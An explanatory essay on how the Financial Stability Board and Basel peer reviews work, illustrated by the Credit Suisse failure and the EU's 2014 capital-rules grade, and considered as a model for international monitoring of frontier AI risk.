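# What financial stability peer review can teach international monitoring of frontier AI risk

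## The Financial Stability Board and why it is proposed as a model for AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body in Basel, Switzerland, that watches the world's financial system for weaknesses and presses governments to carry out the reforms they have agreed. The G20, a group of large advanced and emerging economies, set it up in April 2009, in the middle of a banking crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, and it has no legal power over any of them. It works by consensus, by publishing what it finds, and by peer review, in which officials from some members assess the rules and practice of another. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions that writes the international standards for banks, has no legal power over its members either. (A jurisdiction is a country or territory, or the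 EU as a whole, that makes its own financial rules.)

Several writers on AI governance have proposed a body like the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to monitor the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Whether that is a good idea depends a good deal on how well the FSB has worked, and there are now about seventeen years of evidence to judge it by.

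### What went wrong in 2008

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads until the financial system can no longer provide services that everyone else depends on, such as lending and payments. The usual example is Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, had put a little over 1% of its assets into Lehman's short-term debt. Savers and companies treated such funds like cash. The day after the bankruptcy, the fund announced that its shares, which were supposed to be worth a dollar, were worth 97 cents, and investors started pulling money out of other funds too, including ones that had never lent to Lehman. Those funds were large lenders to ordinary companies, which used the money to pay wages and suppliers while they waited for customers to pay them. So companies with no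 connection to Lehman found it hard to borrow. By the end of the week, the US Treasury had stepped in to guarantee the funds.

An examiner who looked only at the Reserve Primary Fund would have seen a small holding in a well-known bank. The danger lay in the links between firms, and many of those links crossed borders. Lehman ran its European business through a London company that relied on New York for its daily cash. The London company failed the same day its parent filed for bankruptcy, and hedge funds could not withdraw the assets they kept there. British regulators had authority over the London company but not over the parent whose cash it needed. American regulators were in the opposite position. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) similarly describes how a limited number of large firms collapsed and the disruption quickly became worldwide, after years of excessive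 risk-taking, inadequate regulation and borrowing buried in products that few people understood.

Competition between financial centres added to the difficulty caused by missing information. A government that makes its banks hold more capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything) makes them safer but also more expensive to run than banks elsewhere. Some business then moves abroad, and the risk can still spread back across the border. All governments might be better off if they tightened the rules together, but each has a reason to wait for the others to act first. This is why the FSB's founding documents refer so often to a "level playing field", and why members care whether the others have kept their commitments.

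### From the Forum to the Board

The FSB's predecessor was the Financial Stability Forum. In the late 1990s the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of rich industrial democracies, asked Hans Tietmeyer, then president of Germany's central bank, how national supervisors and international institutions could work together better. Tietmeyer proposed the Forum. According to the FSB's own history, the ministers endorsed the idea in Bonn in February 1999 and the Forum first met in Washington that April. BaFin, the German financial regulator, describes the Forum in *Financial Stability Board* as partly a response to the Asian crisis, the currency and banking collapses that began in Thailand in 1997.

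The Financial Stability Forum, set up to bring the world's financial authorities together, had been meeting for nine years when Lehman failed. This doesn't show that such bodies are useless, since nobody can count the crises they may have prevented. But the G20's leaders plainly thought the Forum fell short. In November 2008 they called for it to take in more members, and at their London summit the following April they relaunched it as the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The BIS press release, *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009), gives the aim as "stronger institutional ground with an expanded membership". The FSB included every G20 country, and its members took on commitments, including peer review. It received a charter in September 2009 and a revised one in June 2012, and became a non-profit association under Swiss law in January 2013.

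### How it decides, and what its decisions are worth

The Plenary makes all the decisions that matter. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, it currently has 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions, six from international financial institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and eight from standard-setting and central bank bodies. Their rank matters more than their number. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) reserves the national seats for central bank governors, heads of the main regulators, deputy finance ministers and their immediate deputies, so the people who agree to a reform in Basel are mostly the people who will have to get it adopted at home.

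Below the Plenary, a Steering Committee keeps work moving between meetings. Four standing committees respectively look for vulnerabilities, develop policy, monitor how members implement it, and handle the budget. The chair, currently Andrew Bailey, is also Governor of the Bank of England, and FSB accounts show no pay for the role. The secretariat has 40 people, most of them on loan from member authorities, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, provides its offices. A staff of that size cannot examine the financial systems of 25 jurisdictions, so the members have to examine one another.

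The Plenary decides by consensus. In a 2012 report to the G20, the FSB defended this as one of its strengths, along with "a collegial spirit of mutual trust" among senior officials. But one determined member can delay a text, so the texts that pass will tend to be ones that no member strongly objects to. The Plenary also adopts the FSB's reports, so officials from a jurisdiction under criticism belong to the body that must approve the criticism. An advantage of consensus is that no member can later complain that others imposed a standard on it.

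Under the charter, members commit to implement international financial standards, undergo periodic peer reviews and take part in monitoring. But Article 23 states that the charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", and the charter provides for no fines and no court. The FSB promises only to report periodically on how far members have kept their commitments. Even Russia's current absence from meetings is something the Russian authorities "have agreed" to, according to the FSB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

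The FSB relies mainly on its members to keep their word. Randal Quarles, a former chair who led the 2025 monitoring review, wrote in its foreword that the work rests on an expectation that members will follow through on measures they all agreed to. He added in the same paragraph that the FSB fully respects each jurisdiction's independence in deciding when and how to do so. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a member that can choose when to carry out a promised reform can be years late without technically refusing it.

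### Who does what

The FSB is easy to confuse with the institutions around it, but following one rule shows how their roles differ. If supervisors decide that banks need more capital against trading losses, the Basel Committee negotiates the standard. The standard has no force in any country until national authorities turn it into law or regulation. This is done largely by the Federal Reserve and the other federal banking agencies in the United States, and by the Parliament and the member states' governments in the EU. The Basel Committee then uses its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) to track whether members adopt the Committee's standards on time and to grade how closely their rules match, from compliant to non-compliant. The FSB reports those grades to the G20, along with progress on other reforms.

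The IMF and the World Bank also assess countries through their Financial Sector Assessment Program, which sends staff and outside experts to judge how sound a country's financial system is and how well its authorities supervise it. The assessors are not officials of rival financial centres, and the IMF and the World Bank have far more staff and money than the FSB. FSB peer reviewers use the published assessments as evidence, as the FSB's charter expects, and often start from the IMF's earlier recommendations.

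The FSB mostly coordinates, but it also sets some standards itself. Other committees write the standards for securities markets and insurance, while the FSB sets those for "resolution", the orderly winding-up of a failing financial firm without a taxpayer bailout. Its charter also lets it develop standards where a gap threatens financial stability and falls within no other body's field. If a bank in Milan or Mumbai holds too little capital, only the national supervisor, or possibly the European Central Bank in Milan's case, can order it to raise more.

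### Watching for trouble and checking on promises

*Financial Stability Board (FSB)*, a short page by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes the FSB's task as identifying vulnerabilities in the financial system and proposing and monitoring the action needed to address them. Identifying vulnerabilities requires different evidence from proposing and monitoring action, and it raises different political difficulties.

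The committee that assesses vulnerabilities looks for what could go wrong next in markets. In its latest annual report, the FSB noted that the extra return investors get for holding risky assets instead of government bonds had shrunk to levels last seen just before the 2008 crisis, and that government debt in the median advanced economy was just over 100% of GDP. About twice a year, this work feeds into an Early Warning Exercise, conducted with the IMF, that considers extreme but plausible scenarios.

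The difficulty is that authorities lack information, not that any government has broken a promise. The FSB has had to set up a task force on data about nonbanks (funds and other firms that lend and invest without being banks) because authorities could not judge the risks there from the information they had.

The committee that monitors implementation checks whether governments have done what they said they would. Its evidence is laws, regulations and supervisors' practices. The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* lists six priority areas for monitoring, including Basel III, the bank standards agreed after the 2008 crisis. The results appear each year in a table with a row for each of 24 countries and territories. Colours show whether each reform is in force, and letters show how closely the bank rules match the standard. Because the table names each member, one that has fallen behind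 can look bad next to its competitors.

The FSB published both kinds of work in October 2026. On the 9th it published a peer review that compares members with commitments on the public money that jurisdictions keep in reserve for failing banks. On the 12th, the same day as Bailey's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), it published a report on the cross-border vulnerabilities that stablecoins create. Stablecoins are crypto-assets designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar, and their market is still taking shape.

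A new AI body might copy only one of these two jobs, watching for vulnerabilities or monitoring implementation. It could start watching for vulnerabilities almost at once, given competent staff and some access to what the developers know, but it could not monitor implementation until governments had agreed on something definite enough to check. Governments may well prefer to stop at the first job, since it embarrasses none of them. But a body that only gives warnings can be right and have no effect, and most of what finance can teach about governments putting pressure on one another comes from monitoring implementation. A body that only checked old commitments could also fail, because it could keep reporting good compliance while the technology developed in ways the commitments did not cover.

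### Why people reach for this model

The case for an FSB for frontier AI usually starts from the similarities between AI and banking. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable models, much as banking has about thirty firms so large and interconnected that the FSB lists them by name each year and supervisors hold them to stricter rules. People all over the world, including criminals, can use a model within hours of its release. According to the FSB (2026), Bailey warned G20 finance ministers about frontier AI and cyber risk, and called on authorities to support the safe and responsible release of models. As in banking, a government that slows down its own developers may hand the lead to another country's. There is also little appetite for a treaty. The international AI summits that began in 2023 have produced declarations, but the governments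 whose agreement would count most have shown little wish to bind themselves. The FSB started work after leaders announced it at a summit, without ratification by any parliament.

When the FSB began, its members already had bank supervisors with the legal power to inspect the books, and the Basel Committee had been publishing capital standards since 1988. The FSB coordinates its members' existing powers. Few governments have comparable powers over AI developers, and AI has no equivalent of the capital ratio, a single number that supervisors in different countries can calculate, argue about and compare. It is therefore unclear how much of the FSB's influence comes from its methods, which a new body could copy, and how much comes from the authority its members bring.

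The way to find out is to take particular reviews and ask what the reviewers found, what the member did next, and why. The findings are usually published. The member's response takes more care to establish, because a member can comply formally, by adopting a rule, without complying substantively, which requires that supervisors apply the rule and banks behave differently as a result. The reason for the response is the hardest to establish and matters most to anyone who wants to copy the method. A government that changes its law a year after a critical review may have been responding to the review, a banking scandal, or the IMF, or it may have drafted the bill before the reviewers arrived.

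## Switzerland: what peer reviews saw before and after Credit Suisse failed

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, failed in March 2023, and the government arranged for its larger rival UBS to buy it. Officials from other FSB members had reviewed Switzerland in 2011, and the IMF had assessed it in 2014 and 2019. The FSB had also settled the scope of a second review before the bank failed. The reviewers' advice from both before and after the failure is on record, so one can compare it with what went wrong.

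### How a country review works

The *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews* sets out the procedure, and its March 2017 edition (FSB, 2017) applied to the second Swiss review. Because review is a condition of membership, a government can negotiate the timing and subject but has no right to opt out.

The FSB's committee on standards implementation runs the country reviews and aims for about three a year, so each member should be reviewed roughly every eight years. Each review covers one or two topics, and the committee favours agreed reforms where the member seems to lag and IMF recommendations that are still open. The secretariat consults the government under review to agree on the scope. According to the FSB's *Peer Reviews* page, a country review, unlike an IMF assessment, does not comprehensively analyse a country's financial system or its compliance with international standards. Recent reviews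 have been narrow, including those of Spain and the Netherlands in 2025, which dealt with cyber resilience, and that of Türkiye in November 2026.

A team of three to five officials from other members, led by someone of Plenary rank, then carries out the review. Each official spends five or six weeks on it over six to nine months, and their home authorities cover the cost. Arthur Yuen of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority led the second Swiss team, with officials from the Reserve Bank of Australia, the Bank of Italy, the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the EU's Single Resolution Board.

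The reviewers' main source is a questionnaire, which the government has two months to answer. The team also reads the relevant laws and IMF reports, asks follow-up questions and makes a short visit to meet the authorities. It can meet banks and other market participants on that visit only if the government agrees. The team does not inspect banks, so it depends heavily on what the national supervisor knows and chooses to tell it.

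The secretariat drafts the report with the team, and the government corrects factual errors and adds its comments. The committee then debates the draft. Officials of the reviewed country speak first and may bring a larger delegation than usual. The report makes recommendations but gives no grade, whereas the Basel Committee's assessments of bank rules and the FSB's own October 2026 review of bank-rescue funding do give grades.

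The Plenary gives final approval by consensus, which under the handbook means that no single jurisdiction can block a decision that a clear majority supports. A government that disagrees can have its disagreement printed in the report. It can also ask the Plenary to delete highly market-sensitive information before publication, but not passages that are merely embarrassing. These rules prevent the member under criticism from vetoing the report, but the other officials still have a reason to be gentle, since their own countries will be reviewed too.

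One to two years later, the government sends the committee a short note on its progress. If the government has done little, the committee can propose a letter from the FSB's chair, then a discussion in the Plenary, and finally publication of the Plenary's concerns on the FSB's website, which is the strongest measure the handbook provides for.

### What reviewers told Switzerland before 2023

In 2006 the combined assets of UBS and Credit Suisse were more than seven times Switzerland's annual output. When UBS ran into trouble in 2008, the central bank set up a fund to take up to $60 billion of its hard-to-sell assets, and the state put in 6 billion francs of capital. Parliament responded in 2011 with a "too big to fail" law that required each of the two banks to hold capital of around 19% of its risk-weighted assets (loans and investments, counted according to their risk), well above the international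 minimum.

The FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2012) commended this law and said it had influenced the international debate. The reviewers' criticism was mostly about FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor. FINMA had almost 400 staff, while outside firms did supervisory work for it equivalent to about 800 full-time jobs. Audit firms that the banks hired and paid did most of that work. The reviewers wrote that FINMA did far less supervision itself than other supervisors of global banks did. They wanted it to choose and pay the auditors, and to carry out more inspections itself.

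The reviewers also wanted FINMA to have the power to fine, which IMF assessors had already recommended in 2006–07. FINMA opposed gaining this power. It thought that confiscating profits and removing executives worked better, and that a fine large enough to deter would probably be for conduct that deserved criminal charges anyway. The reviewers answered that fines would help with moderately serious offences, for which criminal cases are slow and require proof of intent.

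Two other pieces of the reviewers' advice look important in hindsight. They warned against large "rebates", reductions in required capital for banks that made themselves easier to wind up. They also wrote that sound bank governance and intensive supervision mattered at least as much as high capital.

The Swiss government gave the public a more positive account of the review. Its press release, *Financial Stability Board appreciates Swiss financial market regulation* (2012), issued the day the review was published, conceded room for improvement in the use of external auditors, but only after the praise. Peer pressure depends on publicity, and the reviewed government is the first to present the findings at home.

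Seven years later, the IMF examined many of the same issues in more detail. Its *Switzerland Financial System Stability Assessment* (2019) concluded that Swiss institutions could withstand severe shocks, but that several critical recommendations from 2014 remained open. The IMF too wanted FINMA, not the banks, to hire and pay the auditors. Its *Technical Note on Financial Safety Net and Crisis Management Arrangements* (2019) added 23 recommendations on failing banks, 17 of them to be completed within two years. FINMA had no written framework for when and how to intervene before a bank was close to collapse. Switzerland had no source of public money to keep a bank running while the authorities restructured it, an absence the IMF staff called "most striking". A private body run by active bankers managed deposit insurance, and it collected money from banks only after a failure and never more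 than 6 billion francs in total.

Switzerland had acted on some of this by March 2023. FINMA had grown to around 550 staff and was carrying out about 40 on-site reviews a year at the two big banks, compared with two in 2007 and 2008. A law in force from January 2023 put bail-in on a firmer legal basis. Bail-in means cancelling a failing bank's shares and turning some of its debt into new shares, so that investors, not taxpayers, absorb the losses. The law also raised the cap on banks' contributions to deposit insurance to at least 8 billion francs, made banks set aside half of their share in advance, and required payouts within seven working days. But the insurer was still a private body with capped contributions and no government backing, and it could not help pay for a restructuring.

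Switzerland had not put other advice into effect. FINMA still could not impose fines, banks still chose and paid their auditors, and the law contained no early-intervention framework. In March 2022 the government had announced a public liquidity backstop (a state guarantee for central bank loans to a large bank in trouble), but it was not yet law. Both big banks had received the maximum rebate on the capital they had to hold in case they were wound up. This was not exactly the rebate the FSB reviewers had discussed in 2012, but at about 3.6% of risk-weighted assets, it went against the spirit of their advice.

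Many of the recommendations needed legislation from parliament, but FINMA could have carried out some of them without a new law. The IMF had asked it to write a policy on recovery plans, in which banks set out how they would save themselves in a crisis. It had also asked FINMA to document how its supervision and resolution divisions share information, and to rehearse emergency lending with the central bank. Four years later, FINMA had done none of these. It had decided to put its effort into resolution because it considered the banks' recovery plans largely stable.

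### The failure of Credit Suisse

In 2021, Credit Suisse lost heavily when Archegos, an American investment firm that traded with borrowed money, collapsed. The bank also had to freeze funds it had built around Greensill, a failed finance company. FINMA opened proceedings over both. The bank's reserves covered large customer withdrawals in October 2022 but were not enough for those in March 2023.

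The FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2024) records that Credit Suisse's capital and liquidity ratios always exceeded the requirements. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it could lose in 30 days of severe stress, and the minimum is 100%. Credit Suisse's daily average for the quarter up to 14 March, before the heaviest withdrawals, was about 153%, yet the bank agreed to sell itself on 19 March.

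The central bank was ready to lend up to 50 billion francs against collateral. That would not be enough, so on 16 March the government issued an emergency ordinance, directly under the constitution, that allowed two more kinds of loan. One was unsecured but put the central bank ahead of other creditors in a bankruptcy. The other also had a federal guarantee, and was essentially the public backstop that had not yet been put into law.

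FINMA had also worked for months with Swiss and foreign authorities on a resolution plan, which the FSB reviewers said was ready to be executed. The plan relied on bail-in, the tool the law had strengthened ten weeks earlier. The Swiss financial news site finews reported that the government, FINMA and the central bank rejected the plan at the last minute on 19 March and chose the sale to UBS.

It is disputed whether the plan would have worked, and nobody has tried a bail-in on a bank of that size. The FSB concluded in October 2023 that its resolution framework had given the Swiss an "executable alternative" to the sale. But the FSB wrote that framework and had an interest in finding it sound. IMF staff were more critical, writing in the IMF's *Technical Note on Systemic Risk Analysis and Stress Testing* that the government-assisted merger had undermined the credibility of the Swiss regime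 and revealed gaps in supervision, resolution and crisis management.

Reviewers assessing compliance can establish whether a government has a tool for handling a failing bank, but it's much harder for them to establish whether ministers will use it in a crisis, just before markets open. Switzerland had passed the necessary law, FINMA had written the plan, and its annual assessment had found no major obstacle to winding up either big bank. When Credit Suisse failed, the authorities chose a different option.

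### The 2024 review and Swiss law since

The second FSB report, published in February 2024, made ten recommendations. The table lists them beside the FSB's advice from 2012 and the IMF's from 2019.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Earlier advice |
|---|---|
| More resources for FINMA to oversee the merged bank | FSB 2012 and IMF 2019, in general terms |
| Rules holding senior managers to account, power to publish enforcement cases, and an early-intervention framework | IMF 2019, on early intervention |
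| FINMA to consider hiring and paying auditors itself | FSB 2012 and IMF 2019 |
| More powers and staff for checking recovery plans | IMF 2019, on staff and policy |
| Power to make big banks change their structure so that they can be wound up | IMF 2019 |
| Published expectations for winding up big banks, and more tests and crisis exercises | IMF 2019, on exercises |
| Clearer criteria for deciding that a bank is no longer viable | None |
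| A permanent law for the public liquidity backstop | IMF 2019, with a different design |
| Banks to prepare enough collateral for central bank loans | IMF 2019, on widening collateral and rehearsing loans |
| Less stigma for banks that use emergency loans, for instance through later disclosure | None |

CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, counted four of the ten as not entirely new. A broader count that includes partial matches gives eight. Swissinfo reported that Pelin Berkmen, who led an IMF mission to Switzerland after the failure, said the 2019 recommendations remained relevant.

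The legal response has been slow. The Federal Council, Switzerland's executive, published a reform plan in April 2024, and a parliamentary inquiry added more than 30 proposals that December. Bloomberg Law's *Swiss Lawmakers Make Over 30 Proposals for Bank Oversight Reform* (2024) reports that the inquiry backed letting FINMA fine individuals as well as banks. Earlier government proposals had covered only banks. The Council welcomed the inquiry's favourable view of its crisis management.

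Since January 2024, large banks have had to hold enough liquidity for 90 days of severe stress. This is the most concrete legal change since the failure, but the government adopted the rule in June 2022, so neither the failure nor the second review prompted it. The central bank has also opened its emergency lending to all Swiss banks. Previously, only systemically important banks qualified.

The remaining supervisory reforms were still proposals when the IMF returned in 2025. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025), based on work completed that August, refers to the authorities' "proposed reforms" and reports that the supervisor, FINMA, needs more legal powers and resources. The IMF's *Detailed Assessment of Observance of the Basel Core Principles* (2025), published in November, identifies significant legal gaps in FINMA's power to intervene early and to enforce its decisions. FINMA has the legal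 power to act against individuals, but the standard of proof is so high that it can seldom use that power.

FINMA has changed its mind on fines. Its *FSAP report 2025 by the International Monetary Fund* highlights the IMF's support for fines, an accountability regime for managers, early intervention and more inspections by FINMA itself. It also highlights the proposal that appeals should no longer suspend FINMA's orders. The banks are less keen on the wider package. Swissinfo reports that UBS has called the government's plan for higher capital requirements "extreme" and intends to push for a weaker bill.

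### Did the reviewers see it coming?

One interpretation, which the record on recovery plans supports well, is that reviewers found the weaknesses but could not make Switzerland fix them. In 2019 the IMF criticised Swiss recovery planning and the lack of an early-intervention framework. By law FINMA could approve a bank's recovery plan but could not reject it or order changes. In 2022 it saw that Credit Suisse's crisis preparations needed work and sent the bank several written reminders, but the bank never activated its plan. If Switzerland had acted on the IMF's advice, FINMA could have done more than send reminders.

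The case is weaker for the missing backstop. The government created the legal basis within days once it wanted to provide the money. A scheme that depositors already knew about might have calmed them earlier, but this is a guess. It is also a stretch to say that reviewers could not compel FINMA to take steps it had considered and thought less urgent or, for fines in 2012, unhelpful.

The opposite interpretation is that the reviewers missed what mattered. The 2012 report repeated FINMA's finding that the big banks' controls over hedge-fund business were satisfactory overall, and noted that the banks had no significant losses in that business in 2008–09. Dealings with Archegos were business of that kind, and investigators later found significant weaknesses in how the banks measured its risks and how much collateral they demanded. The banks' controls may have worsened in the nine years between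 the two findings, but the reviewers had no means of checking FINMA's finding in 2012. The IMF's stability assessments exclude legal risk, operational risk and fraud by design, and several of Credit Suisse's troubles were in or near those categories.

The standard used to assess Switzerland was also flawed. The Basel Committee had given Switzerland's version of the liquidity coverage ratio its highest grade, "compliant", but in the run of March 2023, deposits that customers could withdraw at any time left much faster than the ratio assumes. Reviewers who compare national law with an agreed standard will not find an error in the standard unless they look for it. The FSB's handbook lists the effectiveness of standards among the things to assess, but neither review of Switzerland had questioned this one before the run. This part of the case may apply most directly to AI, since the agreed tests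 for dangerous capabilities are likely to be much less mature than bank liquidity rules were in 2023.

Years before Credit Suisse failed, the reviewers accurately described FINMA's missing powers and its dependence on auditors, but they said little about the bank itself. They rightly wrote in 2012 that governance mattered as much as capital, but this was a general remark about both banks and didn't identify which one was in danger. The reviewers relied on questionnaires and meetings with regulators, so they learned about the regulator. An AI body that used the same method would probably notice that a government had no power to inspect its developers, but probably wouldn't notice that a particular developer was cutting corners.

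Switzerland is discussed here because a bank failed there. A review that led a government to fix a problem quietly would leave no failure to study, so the Swiss case can't show how often reviews work. It also can't show whether Credit Suisse would have survived if Switzerland had taken the reviewers' advice in 2012 and 2019. It does show that publishing reviews and discussing them among peers is not always enough to get a country to act, even a rich and competent one that takes part willingly. In 2012 reviewers told Switzerland to change who pays the auditors, and in 2024 they had to tell it again.

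The history of fines suggests that a review's recommendation may also need a crisis to win political support. IMF assessors recommended fines in 2006–07 and the FSB did so in 2012, without result. Within two years of Credit Suisse's failure, the government and a parliamentary inquiry both supported them. The reviews probably still helped, because the arguments had been in print for more than a decade and nobody had to invent a remedy in a hurry.

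## The European Union: a failing grade on bank capital rules in 2014

On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published an assessment of the EU's bank capital rules and graded them "materially non-compliant", the third of four grades. The United States received "largely compliant" the same day, and every other member graded by then had received "compliant". The FSB officials who reviewed Switzerland had written recommendations, which the Swiss government could present at home as mostly praise, but a low grade is harder to present that way. The Committee could also support its grade with figures, because a capital rule produces a number for every bank and assessors can calculate how much a change in the rule alters it.

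### What a capital ratio measures

A capital requirement limits how much a bank can lend for each euro of its owners' money. Some loans are riskier than others, so regulators give each type of asset a risk weight. The bank multiplies each asset by its weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio is its capital divided by that total.

Suppose a bank has €80 million of capital. It has lent €400 million to large companies and €400 million to small ones, and it holds €200 million of its own government's bonds. The loans have a risk weight of 100% and the bonds a risk weight of zero, so the bank has €800 million of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 80/800, or 10%. Basel III sets a minimum of 8% plus a buffer of 2.5%, or 10.5% in total, so the bank needs €84 million and is €4 million short. It can stay open, but it faces limits on paying dividends.

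Since January 2014, EU law has let banks multiply the risk-weighted amount of many small-firm loans by 0.7619. For example, a bank with €80 million of capital and €800 million of risk-weighted assets, half of them qualifying small-firm loans, can cut those assets to about €705 million. This raises its capital ratio from 10% to 11.4%. If the bank must hold 10.5%, it now needs €74 million of capital instead of €84 million. Its €4 million shortfall becomes a €6 million surplus, although it has raised no capital and its borrowers are as likely to default as before.

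The factor is 8 divided by 10.5. It cancels the new buffer for small-firm loans, so the bank holds the same €32 million against them as it would have under the old 8% rule.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that drafts detailed bank rules and collects data from banks, later calculated that the discount had cut the capital banks had to hold by about €11.7 billion (EBA, 2016). It had raised their average capital ratio, counting only the best-quality capital, by 0.16 percentage points, against an average of 13.1%. About 60% of the relief went to banks in Italy, France and Spain.

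### How the Committee arrives at a grade

The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the current procedure for grading a member's rules, which takes about a year. The member first assesses its own rules while the Committee's secretariat assembles a team from other members' authorities. For the capital rules, the team typically has six experts and a senior leader. The team and the member then agree on a sample of banks, which should normally hold at least 60% of the assets of the banks subject to the standard.

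Two assessors compare each part of the national rules with the Basel text. One flags everything that isn't clearly compliant, and the other strikes out differences in wording that would have no practical effect. The team sends the remaining differences to the member and asks for explanations and data. National rules stricter than Basel count as compliant, but they cannot make up for weaker rules elsewhere. Assessors record the member's reasons for departing from the standard, but good reasons do not improve the grade.

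The team next tests materiality, meaning whether a deviation matters enough to affect the grade. Where possible, it uses data from the sample banks to calculate how much each deviation changes their ratios, much as in the example above. It relies on judgement for deviations that are hard to quantify, such as a missing rule on how banks govern their own risk models. It also considers whether a deviation that is small today could become important within about three years.

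The team then grades each component of the rules by how much its deviations together affect financial stability or fair competition between banks from different countries. A component is "compliant" if they have no effect, "largely compliant" if the effect is limited, "materially non-compliant" if it is significant and "non-compliant" if it is severe. The team starts with the deviations it can measure, and the others can then lower the grade but not raise it.

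The overall grade follows the same logic, but it should also be no more than one step better than the grade of the worst component. A member with a single non-compliant component can therefore normally get no better than the third grade, however good the rest of its rules are. The Committee calls this guideline a "soft expectation", and the team may depart from it.

A separate review team checks the draft, and the assessed jurisdiction comments on it. The Committee approves the report by consensus and prints any minority view in a footnote. Officials from the jurisdiction can speak at that meeting but take no part in the decision.

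### Two results on one day

Mark Zelmer, a senior Canadian bank supervisor, led the team that assessed the EU. Mark Branson, then head of FINMA in Switzerland, led the team for the United States. These are the results, as the Committee gave them in the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) and the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014):

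| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Components graded | 14 | 13 |
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1: internal models for credit risk | 2: securitisation; standard method for market risk |
| Non-compliant | 1: counterparty credit risk | 0 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

Whether the EU had failed depended partly on wording. *Europe barely passes global bank rules test* (Jones, 2014), a Reuters report, described the grade as the lowest above a fail. The Committee renamed the grade "partially non-compliant" in 2025, and it must now explain in its press releases how far a grade is from the top or bottom of the scale.

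The EU's problem with internal models concerned banks that set risk weights using their own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. EU law gave these banks the small-firm discount too, and let them permanently leave some government bonds out of their models and give those bonds a risk weight of zero.

The non-compliant component involved derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate or the price of oil. An airline might use one to fix next year's fuel price. If prices then move in the bank's favour, the airline owes the bank money. If the airline's finances also weaken, that claim is worth less, even though the airline has not missed a payment. Banks record the reduction as a credit valuation adjustment (CVA). Many lost money this way during the 2008 crisis, and Basel III made them hold capital against the risk of the adjustment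 growing. EU law waived this requirement for derivatives with most non-financial companies, with pension funds and with many governments.

The EBA (2015) asked banks to recalculate their requirements without the exemptions. For the 26 banks that could do so, the capital required for this risk rose from €12.4 billion to €31.1 billion. The capital ratio would have fallen by more than 0.2 percentage points at eighteen of them, and by more than three points at one. The exemptions for companies and governments had the largest effect, and the one for pension funds had the smallest. The EBA attributed the EU's overall grade largely to this component.

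The American deviations had smaller effects but also came partly from politics. Basel's method for securitisation, which means pooling loans and selling claims on the pool to investors, relied on ratings from credit rating agencies. After the crisis, the US Congress banned bank regulators from using such ratings, so the regulators wrote their own formula. They said it was stricter on average, but the assessors found that it gave materially lower risk-weighted assets at some banks. The US authorities had also made a temporary Basel rule on market risk permanent, which materially affected a few banks.

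The American grade may have been too generous. Seven of the 15 large banks in the assessment were still waiting for approval to use the advanced Basel methods, and in the meantime they had no explicit capital charge for CVA. The assessors wrote in the full US report, the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), that these banks' ratios weren't comparable with those of foreign banks. They did not grade the delay as a breach, because the Basel text sets no time limit for approval. Favouritism towards the Americans is an unlikely explanation, since five of the seven experts on the team came from the European Commission or EU member states.

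### Who wanted the exceptions

The derivatives exemption came mainly from the European Parliament. In May 2012, its economic committee unanimously approved a report by Othmar Karas, an Austrian member, that contained exemptions for companies and pension funds. That November, the International Regulatory Strategy Group (2012), a finance-industry body in London, and its Paris counterpart wrote to Michel Barnier, the EU commissioner in charge of financial regulation, to support the exemptions and ask that they also cover companies outside the EU.

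They argued that another new EU law had already excused companies from posting collateral (assets pledged to cover what they might owe) when they used derivatives to reduce business risks. If banks had to hold more capital for those same contracts, they would charge more for them, and companies might stop protecting themselves. AFME, the lobby for Europe's financial markets industry, made the same case. The EBA concluded instead that a capital charge makes the most sense for these contracts, because a bank faces the most CVA risk when its customer posts no collateral.

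Germany was among those pressing for lower capital requirements on loans to small firms. *Die Basel III Implementierung in der EU* (Schlake) links the German demands to companies' reliance on banks, rather than markets, for finance. The EBA examined the proposed reduction in 2012 and found too little evidence to justify it (EBA, 2015), but Parliament and the member states adopted it anyway.

The EU could have avoided much of the conflict with Basel. The Basel standards are meant for large banks that operate internationally, but the EU applies one set of rules to all of its roughly 8,000 banks. The Brussels think tank Bruegel points out in *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014) that the EU would have complied if it had limited its concessions to small and medium-sized banks. Bruegel attributes the single set of rules partly to the influence of the large banks.

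The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) welcomed the programme but disputed some findings as matters of interpretation. It also stressed that the EU's legislators had introduced the small-firm discount deliberately, to protect lending and jobs. A cross-party group of members of the European Parliament was blunter, dismissing the Committee as "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency" that could not change what elected institutions had decided. The G20's leaders, including those of the largest EU states, had repeatedly endorsed Basel III at their summits, but the Parliament had not taken part in those endorsements.

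### What the EU changed afterwards

Within three months the EBA recommended that the EU reconsider all the derivatives exemptions, and possibly remove them, once the Committee had finished revising its own CVA rules. Under EU law, the Commission could amend some of the CVA provisions directly, but not the article containing the main exemptions. Parliament and the member states would have had to pass a new law to change it.

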